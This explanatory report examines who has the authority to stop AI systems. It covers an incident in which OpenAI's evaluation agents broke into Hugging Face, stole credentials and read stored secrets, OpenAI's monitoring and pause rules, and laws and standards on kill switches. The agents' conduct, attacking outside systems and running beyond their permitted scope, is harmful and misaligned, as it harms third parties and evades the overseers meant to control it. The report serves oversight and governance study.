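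Even after news of the attack, OpenAI didn't suspect its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a possible victim. Two days later, OpenAI's own alert prompted the investigation that connected the two events. Hugging Face had cut off access a week earlier. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also gone to law enforcement by then.

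Hugging Face could stop the attack only on its own systems. Between 13 and 19 July, agents kept attacking OpenAI's research network. This is a clear example of Perez's argument that stopping an AI agent at one point can leave it active elsewhere. It is also uncertain how much of the decline in activity Hugging Face caused. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, before the company cut off access, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

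### Ten days to finish stopping

OpenAI's responders made the first stops 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. During that time, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took full control of one of the underlying machines. The responders first had to work out that the alert came from an evaluation.

Completing the stop took much longer. OpenAI had shut down the reported work on that family of research models by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July it shut down another saved version it had found still in use. By then everybody at the company had a strong reason to stop these models, and its executives were receiving regular reports. The remaining obstacle was that staff can't switch off a copy of a model they don't know is running.

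OpenAI is building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent. Anyone with the authority to halt a model will need similar tools. Without them, a person who orders a stop may learn much later that the order never reached part of the system.

### The pauses of August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It said it was slowing down because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework.

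OpenAI doesn't name the person who ordered the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended it publicly, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety. He probably approved a decision that caused such expense and delay, but it's unclear whether the idea came from him, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee.

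It is also unclear whether the framework required the pause. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which suggests that its leaders relied at least partly on their own judgement. They chose caution this time, but leaders with that discretion could also decide not to pause, and the framework would then give staff little ground for objecting.

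The restarts were more careful than the one on 7 July. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had paused its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each job, which could resume only once it met new security requirements. Safety work had priority. Many of Astra's jobs were still waiting in mid-August.

Anthropic took a different position that month, saying its most capable models wouldn't require a pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to the same Axios article. The two positions are compatible, since the companies had different models and had dealt with different incidents. But Anthropic's position depends on someone checking that staff follow the safeguards and being able to stop the work if they don't.

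### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI's plan for future incidents is more specific about halting a running model. Automated monitors examine what an agent does and what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect something worrying. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

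An agent could therefore run for about an hour after the monitors first detect a problem, plus the time the pause takes. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, points out that OpenAI hasn't published how long it takes to stop an agent after the first alert. An hour is much shorter than the five and a half hours of 19 July, but agents can do a lot in that time. On 11 July, agents posted stolen Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first obtaining internal data from one of the company's servers.

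Most importantly, the new rule requires staff to pause a run when they are unsure whether an alert is false. On 27 June, staff could let the run continue because they weren't convinced that it was dangerous. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could hardly have done after confirming the activity behind it. On 19 July, the rule would have required a pause at 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. Both examples assume that the monitors would have classed the activity as severe and that staff could have found the right run to pause.

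This rule will cause some needless pauses. Suppose the teams receive 20 severe alerts a month, of which two are real, and clear 12 of the 18 false ones within 30 minutes. They would pause for the two real problems and for six false alarms. The rule is worthwhile if each real pause prevents, on average, more than three times the harm that a needless one causes. OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

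When three teams are paged, each might expect another to pause the run, particularly if the researchers who own it are asking for a few more minutes. OpenAI's published plan makes the teams jointly responsible and doesn't name a single person or team to make the decision. The company is, however, working on infrastructure that would end an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. That would make a team's silence much less dangerous, but it wouldn't help if a team answered and then argued until the half hour had passed.

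OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown, and it already uses a limited version of this with customers. In a service that lets other companies build on its models, a monitor can end an agent's conversation, and OpenAI tells customers that they can't resume it. OpenAI also describes an arrangement in which the monitor pauses a session and the user decides whether to continue.

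They differ in who has the authority to restart. A user who wants her task finished may let the agent continue without looking closely, much as an offshore supervisor behind schedule might restart a lift. But if nobody can resume a conversation, a customer stopped by a false alarm loses her place in the work, and OpenAI warns that its monitoring can flag legitimate activity as well as miss real problems. For training runs, the August plan leaves it to OpenAI to decide whether to restart.

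### Whether the chief executive should decide

A chief executive is well placed to decide on a long pause. Everyone in the company has to comply, and she can move staff and money to fix the problem. She can also accept setbacks that no on-call engineer could impose, such as holding back the largest planned training run. OpenAI's August pause shows that a company can make such a decision. When the chief executive publicly takes responsibility for it, outsiders also know whom to hold accountable.

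She is badly placed to halt an agent, though, because she is usually the last to hear about a technical problem. In early July, even the leaders responsible for incident response at OpenAI hadn't grasped what the agents were doing. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days from the first entry into its production systems. Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months, are far too slow for such an event, and board meetings probably are too.

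Commercial pressure makes even the slower decisions difficult. According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their approaches to pausing diverged. Like the nurse who fears a reprimand, a chief executive who fears losing the company's lead will wait for stronger evidence of danger before pausing a training run. A serious incident would also hurt the company, which gives her a reason to pause on weaker evidence, but the loss from a delay is more certain and comes sooner.

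Some pressure for restraint has come from inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI developers called for an international capacity to slow the automated development of AI. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators within the companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day, but notes that the proposal concerns the pace of development and doesn't settle who may stop a system in operation. An evaluator inside the company could still give the board information that hadn't passed through the chief executive.

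Outsiders who lack that access depend on what the company chooses to tell them. After the Hugging Face incident, 31 members of Congress sent OpenAI a letter with more than 23 questions. Goryachev reports that Greg Casar, who co-led the letter, called the company's unwillingness to provide the requested information "deeply concerning".

It makes sense to give these decisions to different people. An on-call engineer can halt a dangerous agent within minutes, and the chief executive can decide whether to stop training for a month. The board or an outside evaluator could review the case for restarting after a serious incident, when there is more time to decide and the commercial pressure to resume is strongest. An engineer's right to pause a run would achieve little if an executive facing a launch date could restart it the next morning.

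## What laws and standards say about who may stop an AI system

The EU AI Act requires companies to build a way of stopping "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, policing and medicine. Organisations that use these systems must suspend them when they may be dangerous. The Act leaves each organisation to decide which of its staff will stop them.

### The people who oversee a high-risk system

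Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply the system in a form that lets its overseers disregard or reverse a single output. Under Article 14(4)(e), overseers must also be able to interrupt the whole system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". A provider meets this requirement by building the button, even if nobody presses it. Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state. For the sepsis alert, it could mean silence or a display of the last reliable scores, and a nurse needs to know which before she stops the alert.

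Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This would rule out the worst feature of the invented hospital's policy, under which a pharmacist may suspend the alert but has no login. The word "assign" suggests that oversight is a task as well as a permission.

However, Article 26(2) does not specify how many people must oversee the system, their rank or their shifts, and Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. The hospital could train all 20 people, give each of them a login and probably comply, without making any one of them responsible on a given night. The Act also does not define "authority", so a nurse could formally have it while a consultant overrules her in practice.

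Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend its use of a system if it has "reason to consider" that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. The duty falls on the hospital as an organisation, and the Act doesn't settle whose doubts count as the hospital's. If a nurse suspects a fault at 2 a.m. on Sunday and the medical director hears about it on Monday, the hospital could argue that it had no reason to suspend the alert until Monday.

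The lactate fault shows another gap in the duty to suspend, which covers risks that arise when the deployer follows the provider's instructions. If those instructions require lactate in millimoles per litre, the hospital wasn't following them that night, so the duty arguably didn't apply. A court might read the article more broadly, and either way the hospital would have broken a separate duty to follow the instructions. Perez makes the related objection that the provider writes the instructions and the deployer has no independent way to find the remaining risks.

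Article 14(5) requires at least two competent, trained and authorised people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric system, such as one that picks out faces in a crowd, before a deployer acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate, and those are some of the most likely uses. The Act doesn't require a second person's approval to press the stop button, which avoids the problem of the two nurses who had to agree.

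Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A European hospital with a sepsis alert would probably have until August 2028 to comply.

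### Two voluntary standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Under GOVERN 2.1 of the framework, organisations should document roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risk, and make these clear throughout the organisation. Under MANAGE 2.4, they should have working mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. They should also assign people responsibility for doing this and make sure those people understand it.

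The NIST framework comes closer than the AI Act to giving someone the authority to stop a system, because it says that responsibility for deactivation itself should be assigned. It also covers more situations, since an alert that pages staff about healthy patients is inconsistent with its intended use whether or not the hospital followed the instructions. But an organisation could still assign the responsibility to a committee that meets once a month, and nobody enforces the framework.

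ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is less demanding. According to Perez, its guidance suggests a rollback plan, support for turning features off, advice to users on how and when to override the system, and human authority to override the system's decisions. The guidance presents these as matters to consider, so an organisation could follow the standard without being able to stop its system.

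### Seven binding rules among forty

Perez examined 40 laws, international agreements, technical standards and company frameworks on AI, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. He counted any rule that lets a public authority order a halt, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires the system to be built with a means of stopping it. The seven are the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, a Vietnamese law and a Californian one.

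Only the EU AI Act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law are aimed at a system in operation. The others mostly restrict a service or its use. California's law, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

Perez considers Vietnam's division of responsibility the most complete. In a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and deployers and users must record and report what happened. A state agency may also require a suspension. None of the 40 documents settles who may authorise a system's return to service, or on what evidence.

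Perez's count of seven laws under which somebody could stop an AI system is probably too low. Perez left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, and a transport regulator can take a self-driving car off the road without a law specifically on AI.

### Incidents in which nobody stopped the system

Perez studied AI incidents to test whether missing rules matter in practice, and found no stop in about 80% of cases. He took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, and set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the other 1,400. For each incident, both models read the database's summary and up to eight reports. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

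For each incident, the models recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether it could have been stopped. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop.

| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 | 42% |
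| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 | 10% |

Only 32 of the 241 stops came from built-in technical cut-offs. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off systems in the remaining 34.

Perez cites COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, as an example of missing authority. American courts used it in bail and sentencing decisions for years after researchers documented its errors and racial skew. Switching it off would have been easy, but neither the courts that heard challenges to it nor anyone else stopped it.

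The coding of the 340 unused stops doesn't record how many people could have acted, whether each was waiting for another, or whether somebody had considered a stop and decided against it, so these cases shouldn't be treated as evidence for diffusion of responsibility. A single named manager who chose to keep a profitable system running would count the same as 20 nurses who each left the decision to the rest.

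In the study, "missing authority" often means that nobody could force the operator to stop its system, even though the operator could have switched it off at any time. In 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop, the two models disagreed about whether the authority was missing or available but unused. When no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available but unused, which biases the results against his argument that authority is missing.

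### How far to trust the coding

Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the models' answers matched in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what had stopped the system, and in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on feasibility was a modest 0.32. The split between unused and missing stops depends on these feasibility judgments.

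Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty or importance, and changed the coding in five. The sample is too small and too selective to give an error rate for the whole study.

The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule, which counted deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as cases of missing legal authority because the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Perez acknowledges that no one can reliably screen such content in advance, so a reader could reasonably classify many of these cases as technical instead.

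He tested this by reclassifying as technical the 78 cases that the convention had settled after the models disagreed, which lowered the legal share of missing stops from 80% to 68%. But the models had also applied the convention themselves, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 were technical, the legal share would be 257 out of 632, or about 41%, and missing technology would become the more common problem. That assumption is extreme, because the models might have coded some of those cases as legal without the convention. Still, the claim that stops are usually missing for lack of authority depends on how one classifies deepfakes.

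The pattern reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
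| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

A law that gives someone the right to stop a robot will therefore achieve little unless it also requires the manufacturer to build a working stop control. However, the agentic group has only 35 incidents, and Perez didn't plan this comparison in advance. Despite its name, the physical group also includes chatbots, which were involved in 18 of its 51 technical gaps, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

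Agentic systems were nevertheless stopped more often overall, in 32% of incidents compared with 18% for non-agentic ones. Institutions may be warier of machines that act alone, or those machines may be more dangerous, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it probably misses cases such as a nurse suspending a faulty alert before it hurts anyone. The true share of dangerous systems that somebody stops is therefore probably higher than 20%.

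### Korea's many authorities

Under Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central administrative agency may ask the developer, provider or user of an AI system to activate an "emergency shutdown" if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Unlike the EU's duty to suspend, this duty doesn't depend on the company's own view of the risk.

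But the power resembles the hospital's list of 20 people, because every agency may act, none has to, and each could assume that another is dealing with the problem. The law also doesn't specify whether the request should go to the developer, the provider or the user. Perez doubts that such a dispersed power could meet a real emergency. That prediction is based on the text of the law, and it may be too pessimistic where one agency clearly oversees the activity, as a transport ministry does with self-driving cars.

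An older Korean law also lets an agency order a shutdown, but the company may have no way to carry it out, because under that law the science minister can recommend that companies build a shutdown function but can't require it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, requires providers of high-impact AI to assign people to oversee it. It also lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

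### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Fable 5 had been public for three days. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government had no law written for stopping an AI model, and it used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain. It never published the stop order or its legal basis. An executive order signed a week earlier had given AI security tasks to several senior officials without putting any one of them in charge. Perez notes that none of them was involved in the stop.

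The government pointed to a demonstrated way of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a commercial reason to object, but outsiders couldn't judge the dispute without seeing the government's evidence.

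The order shows that a government can stop a model quickly when one company controls access to it. Its effects also went well beyond its wording. American users lost access to both models, as did the cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies Mythos 5 was intended for. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the bypass. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

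### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a dedicated power to stop an AI system. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

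These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Once a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

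The definition of a covered incident includes events of very different severity. One part requires at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Another includes any case in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which, read literally, could include an agent tidying the wrong folder. The proportionality requirement would have to be the main way of distinguishing such minor errors from disasters.

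A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, which is about 15 times the average daily revenue from the system for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold.

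The bill identifies one official who may order a stop, which is a clear improvement on Korea's arrangement. But it doesn't require her to order one, so she would have override authority without being a holder. The bill also sets no conditions for restarting the system. A company would have to preserve the model and its records and confirm that it had carried out the order, but it wouldn't have to name the person who receives the order or the person who carries it out.

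According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which became public days before the bill was introduced. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in an evaluation. The government could argue that a test is no longer controlled once the agents are on another company's servers. But the bill also covers only systems that a company makes available to others, and the model that did most of the damage was an unreleased prototype.

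As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still with the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January, because otherwise he would have to introduce it again. House Democrats had just elected him chair of their caucus, which should help him in the next Congress.

### Rival bills

Other bills give more attention to evidence and technical standards. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, would require developers of the most powerful models to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. These duties could give an official better grounds for ordering a stop. As introduced, the bill would also override some state laws on AI. In November, Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, was rewriting it to override only weaker state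 laws and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Two other bills are both called the AI Emergency Button Act. The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one on 16 September, and Tom Kean Jr introduced the other in the House on 24 September.

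In 2024, California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative under their control. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

### Objections to a government-held stop

A government will usually be slower than the company. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary would then have to consult two other officials. The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for about two days. The bill's power would be more useful against a company that knows about a danger and refuses to stop, or against a problem that lasts weeks.

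The government would also depend on the company to carry out the order. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) objects that the bill would still rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate.

The fines give companies a strong reason to cooperate, but even a willing company may be unable to stop a system quickly. OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop every copy of the models behind the Hugging Face attack.

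A single order may not be enough to stop some AI systems. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, a security company, told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent, including the model, its tools, the processors and the power supply. Different firms often control these, so an order to one firm may leave the agent running. A sufficiently capable agent might also resist being stopped, although Perez found apparent resistance in only two of the 1,213 incidents.

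Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, warned that shutting down a model could disrupt the work of businesses that rely on it overnight. Such disruption raises *W*, the harm from a needless stop in the earlier formula, so the more hospitals and banks depend on a model, the stronger the evidence of danger an official needs before stopping it. Suspending one pattern of use keeps *W* smaller than a full shutdown does, which is a good reason for the bill's graduated measures.

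The June order illustrates the risk of misuse. An official who can stop a model without publishing her evidence could do it to punish a company or favour its competitor, and nobody outside could tell. The Kill Switch Act would improve on this by requiring a report to Congress and allowing an appeal, but a company that won its appeal after two months would already have lost two months of business.

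These objections don't show that companies should decide alone. A developer knows the most about its model but also loses the most from a stop, and the harm may fall on people who never chose to use it. Agencies and courts ordered 99 of the 241 stops in Perez's data (about 41%). In 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, after flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. The agency could draw on decades of experience with aircraft, whereas governments are only beginning to learn to evaluate AI models.

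Deployers would need to prepare for such an order, and most seem unready even to stop their own agents. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The software company Kiteworks ran the survey, and it has an interest in a high figure because it sells security products. But a hospital with no tested way to stop its agent would have to work out who could do it, and how, after the order had arrived.

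## How to appoint a holder, and how the appointment can fail

The invented hospital lets any of 20 people suspend its sepsis alert if it "misbehaves". It could replace that policy with a one-page document that gives the decision to a single role at every hour of the week. No study appears to have tested the terms below as a set, but most address failures that happened at real organisations.

| Term | Wording for the sepsis alert |
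|---|---|
| Role | The site manager, the senior nurse who runs the hospital on each shift, must decide whether to suspend the alert. |
| Rank | She acts with the medical director's authority. No other doctor may reverse a suspension. |
| Independence | For this duty she answers to the medical director, and not to the team that runs the sepsis programme. |
| Triggers | She must suspend the alert if the average lactate result over an hour, from at least ten patients, is more than three times normal. She must decide within 15 minutes if hourly pages exceed three times the usual number or if anyone reports a suspected fault. She must decide within a day if the share of patients with an alert stays 50% above normal for a week. |
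| Default | When the lactate or hourly trigger fires, the software marks every page "unverified" until she decides. |
| Access | She tests her login at the start of each shift. The developer's contract lets the hospital suspend the alert without asking. |
| Deputies | The senior doctor on call comes first, then the executive on call. Either may suspend the alert if she refuses. |
| Handover | The outgoing manager passes on any open doubts, and the switchboard records the new holder's name. |
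| Protection | The hospital disciplines nobody for an honest report, an honest suspension or an honest decision to leave the alert on. |
| Restart | The medical director decides within 12 hours, once staff have found the cause and checked a sample of new scores. |
| Drills | Staff suspend the alert for ten minutes four times a year, at least once at night without warning. |
| Records | The holder writes down every trigger, what she decided, when and why. |

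### Rank and independence

The site manager is awake, in the building and in touch with every ward, so she can notice a pattern that staff on a single ward would miss. A consultant would outrank her but might be operating, or asleep at home. The medical director makes up for her lower rank by lending her his authority for this one decision. A consultant who disagrees can take it up with him, but the alert stays off in the meantime. He has to tell the consultants this himself, because they may not believe a nurse who has to explain her own authority at 2 a.m.

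The team that brought in the alert wants it to succeed, and may have promised the hospital's board that it would. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, Wallace, who runs AI and data governance at Adobe, describes a way to keep such teams from making the final decision. Every AI system at Adobe has a named owner, who can take a problem to a central steering committee. The committee reports to the company's trust and security organisation instead of the product team, so the person who can refuse a product doesn't work for someone who gains from launching it. Wallace would ask any company who has the authority to stop a model, whether that person knows it is their job, and whether they have the standing to do it when it upsets a colleague's plans.

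These are good questions, but the article is one practitioner's description of a programme Wallace runs. It includes no case in which Adobe stopped a model and no figures on incidents before and after the change. It also leaves open whether an owner may stop a system alone or has to wait for the committee, which would matter a great deal if a system failed outside working hours.

### Triggers, access and a way to carry on

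The site manager must suspend the alert when the lactate trigger is met, because an average that triples within an hour is almost certainly caused by a problem in the laboratory or its software. A real outbreak of infection could cause a surge in pages, so in that case she has to find out how some of the patients are before she decides. The weekly trigger is for slow changes like the one at Michigan, where the share of patients with an alert rose well before the daily count did.

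A login is useless if the developer runs the software on its own servers and the contract doesn't let the hospital switch it off. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises this as an open question for companies whose suppliers build AI into their products. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, point out that a bank's named owner has no real authority unless the supplier's contract grants it. They also want contracts to require prompt notice of incidents and of changes to the model. The hospital wouldn't have learned of the lactate fault from such a notice, because its own laboratory made the change.

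Duffus and May add that if managers won't disable a failing system because essential work would stop with it, the kill switch "exists only on paper". While the sepsis alert is off, the hospital could have nurses check every patient against a printed list of warning signs every two hours. In the earlier example, leaving a faulty alert on did four times as much harm as suspending a sound one, so the holder should suspend the alert when the chance of a fault is above 20%. If the printed checks halve the harm from suspending a sound alert, her threshold falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 4), or about 11%, so she can reasonably stop it earlier without having to be braver.

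Banks don't seem to have done much of this work. Duffus and May cite a survey of 230 US banking professionals in which about 72% said they felt least prepared for either kill-switch procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators. The combined figure doesn't show how many chose kill-switch procedures. Duffus and May work for Wolters Kluwer, which ran the survey and sells compliance services to banks.

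### Protection, restart, drills and records

The protection has to cover both missed faults and needless suspensions. A hospital that punished only missed faults would push the site manager to suspend the alert whenever anyone complained. Protecting honest decisions doesn't excuse her for ignoring a trigger, because the appointment obliges her to decide.

The medical director decides whether to restart the alert because that decision is less urgent and needs evidence that the site manager can't gather during a night shift. The 12-hour limit also helps the site manager, who can suspend the alert knowing that somebody will review it by lunchtime. The team that runs the programme can't wear her down with requests to switch it back on, because she doesn't make that decision.

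A drill should include a doctor who objects, since staff are least likely to have practised that part. The hospital can time how long the switchboard takes to reach the holder and how long she takes to log in, and check whether every ward notices that the alert is off. It must also record decisions to leave the alert on. If it records only suspensions, nobody will learn about the nights when a trigger fired but the alert stayed on.

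### Whether anyone answers

Suppose the hospital switchboard can reach the site manager 90% of the time, and each of her two deputies equally often. If only the manager holds the authority, then one night in ten the hospital can't reach anyone who can decide. If the deputies can also decide, and the three people's absences are independent, that falls to one night in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

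But if the switchboard tries each person for ten minutes before moving to the next, the search can take 30 minutes. It could instead page all three at once, with a rule that after three minutes, whoever is highest on the list among those who have answered must decide. The fixed order keeps the three from waiting for one another. However, paging all three will often wake two people who aren't needed.

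The figure of 99.9% also depends heavily on the absences being independent. Suppose that on 2% of nights something, such as a major accident or a phone system failure, puts all three out of reach together. If the switchboard can still reach each of them 90% of the time overall, at least one is reachable only about 97.9% of the time, and nobody is available to decide on about one night in 50. A third deputy would raise this only to 98.0%, because she would be out of reach on the same nights. The hospital would gain more from a deputy who works elsewhere and uses a different phone network. Shared computer systems are a particular concern, since the update that breaks the alert may also break the paging.

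### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Thirty minutes is far too long for some systems. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million through a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

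The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped that function once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether Power Peg still worked.

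In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares that it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares.

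Knight's staff missed a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the open, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted. This looks like diffusion of responsibility, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so the recipients may not have known there was anything to act on. Making one person responsible for reading the emails would have helped in either case.

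The second chance came at the opening, when senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, gave no automatic warnings and lagged when trading was heavy. They could see something was wrong but couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

Knight then left its technology team to find the fault while the router kept trading, much as Chevron's crews worked on a leaking pipe while the unit ran. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made the old function start there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The SEC's order doesn't establish who had the authority to disconnect the router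 or whether anyone proposed it. A rule to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards would have spared the team that decision during the crisis.

### When an automatic stop must come first

Even a prompt, well-informed holder would have been too slow to enforce Knight's limit. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit within the first second. Ten minutes spent looking for a deputy would have added about $1.5 billion to those positions.

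An automatic stop can be worthwhile here even if most of its activations are false alarms. Suppose cutting off the router for ten minutes would cost Knight $1 million in lost business, while leaving a fault running for ten minutes would cost $100 million, which is close to its average rate of loss that morning. The stop would save money on average if more than about 1% of its activations were for real faults. Elsewhere in the firm, Knight already had similar software that shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they passed their loss limits.

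False sepsis pages cause harm over hours, so the hospital only marks them automatically and leaves the decision about suspension to a person. AI agents can cause harm faster, as in the trading case, which is why OpenAI wants its agents to be shut down automatically when severe problems occur.

An organisation can also slow the system down enough for a person to stop it in time. Perez observes that a speed limit can keep a train's braking distance safe, though no rule can shorten that distance. If an AI agent may delete no more than ten files a minute and the search for a holder takes at most 30 minutes, the agent can delete at most 300 files before somebody answers. A tighter limit reduces the damage further but makes the agent less useful every day, even when nothing goes wrong.

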